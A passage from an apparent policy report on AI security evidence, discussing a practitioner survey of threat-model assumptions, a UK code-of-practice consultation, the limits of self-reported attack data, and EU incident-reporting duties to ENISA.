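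*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse et al., 2024) surveyed 271 practitioners about how they used AI and compared the answers with the assumptions behind the six most-studied attacks. Each assumption matched some real systems, but researchers often assumed that attackers had information that is rarely available to them in practice. This finding is less reassuring for federated learning, where every client normally receives the model's weights.

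These surveys covered machine learning in general and predate most of the 2025 and 2026 attacks described above. In its 2024 consultation on its code, the UK government instead asked whether respondents supported the proposal. DSIT's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* reports that 80% endorsed it and that support for individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. These figures measure support for principles such as regular updates, not whether firms can deliver them.

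Self-reports can't establish how common attacks are, because respondents can only report the ones they noticed. A firm may also prefer not to admit an attack, and the person who answers may not be the one who would have seen it. A firm's belief that it could patch a model also doesn't show how quickly it would do so. Timing real repairs would give better evidence. Tokarev and Itach did this when they checked which llama.cpp flaws were still open months after reporting them.

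The EU's new reporting duty may provide some of this evidence. Manufacturers have to describe the fix as well as the attack, so their notifications could show how long repairs take, at least for detected attacks. Every two years, ENISA must use the notifications to prepare a technical report on trends in cybersecurity risks and submit it to the Cooperation Group set up under NIS2, with the first due by September 2028. The Act doesn't require ENISA to publish this report, but relevant information from it has to go into ENISA's report on the state of cybersecurity in the Union.
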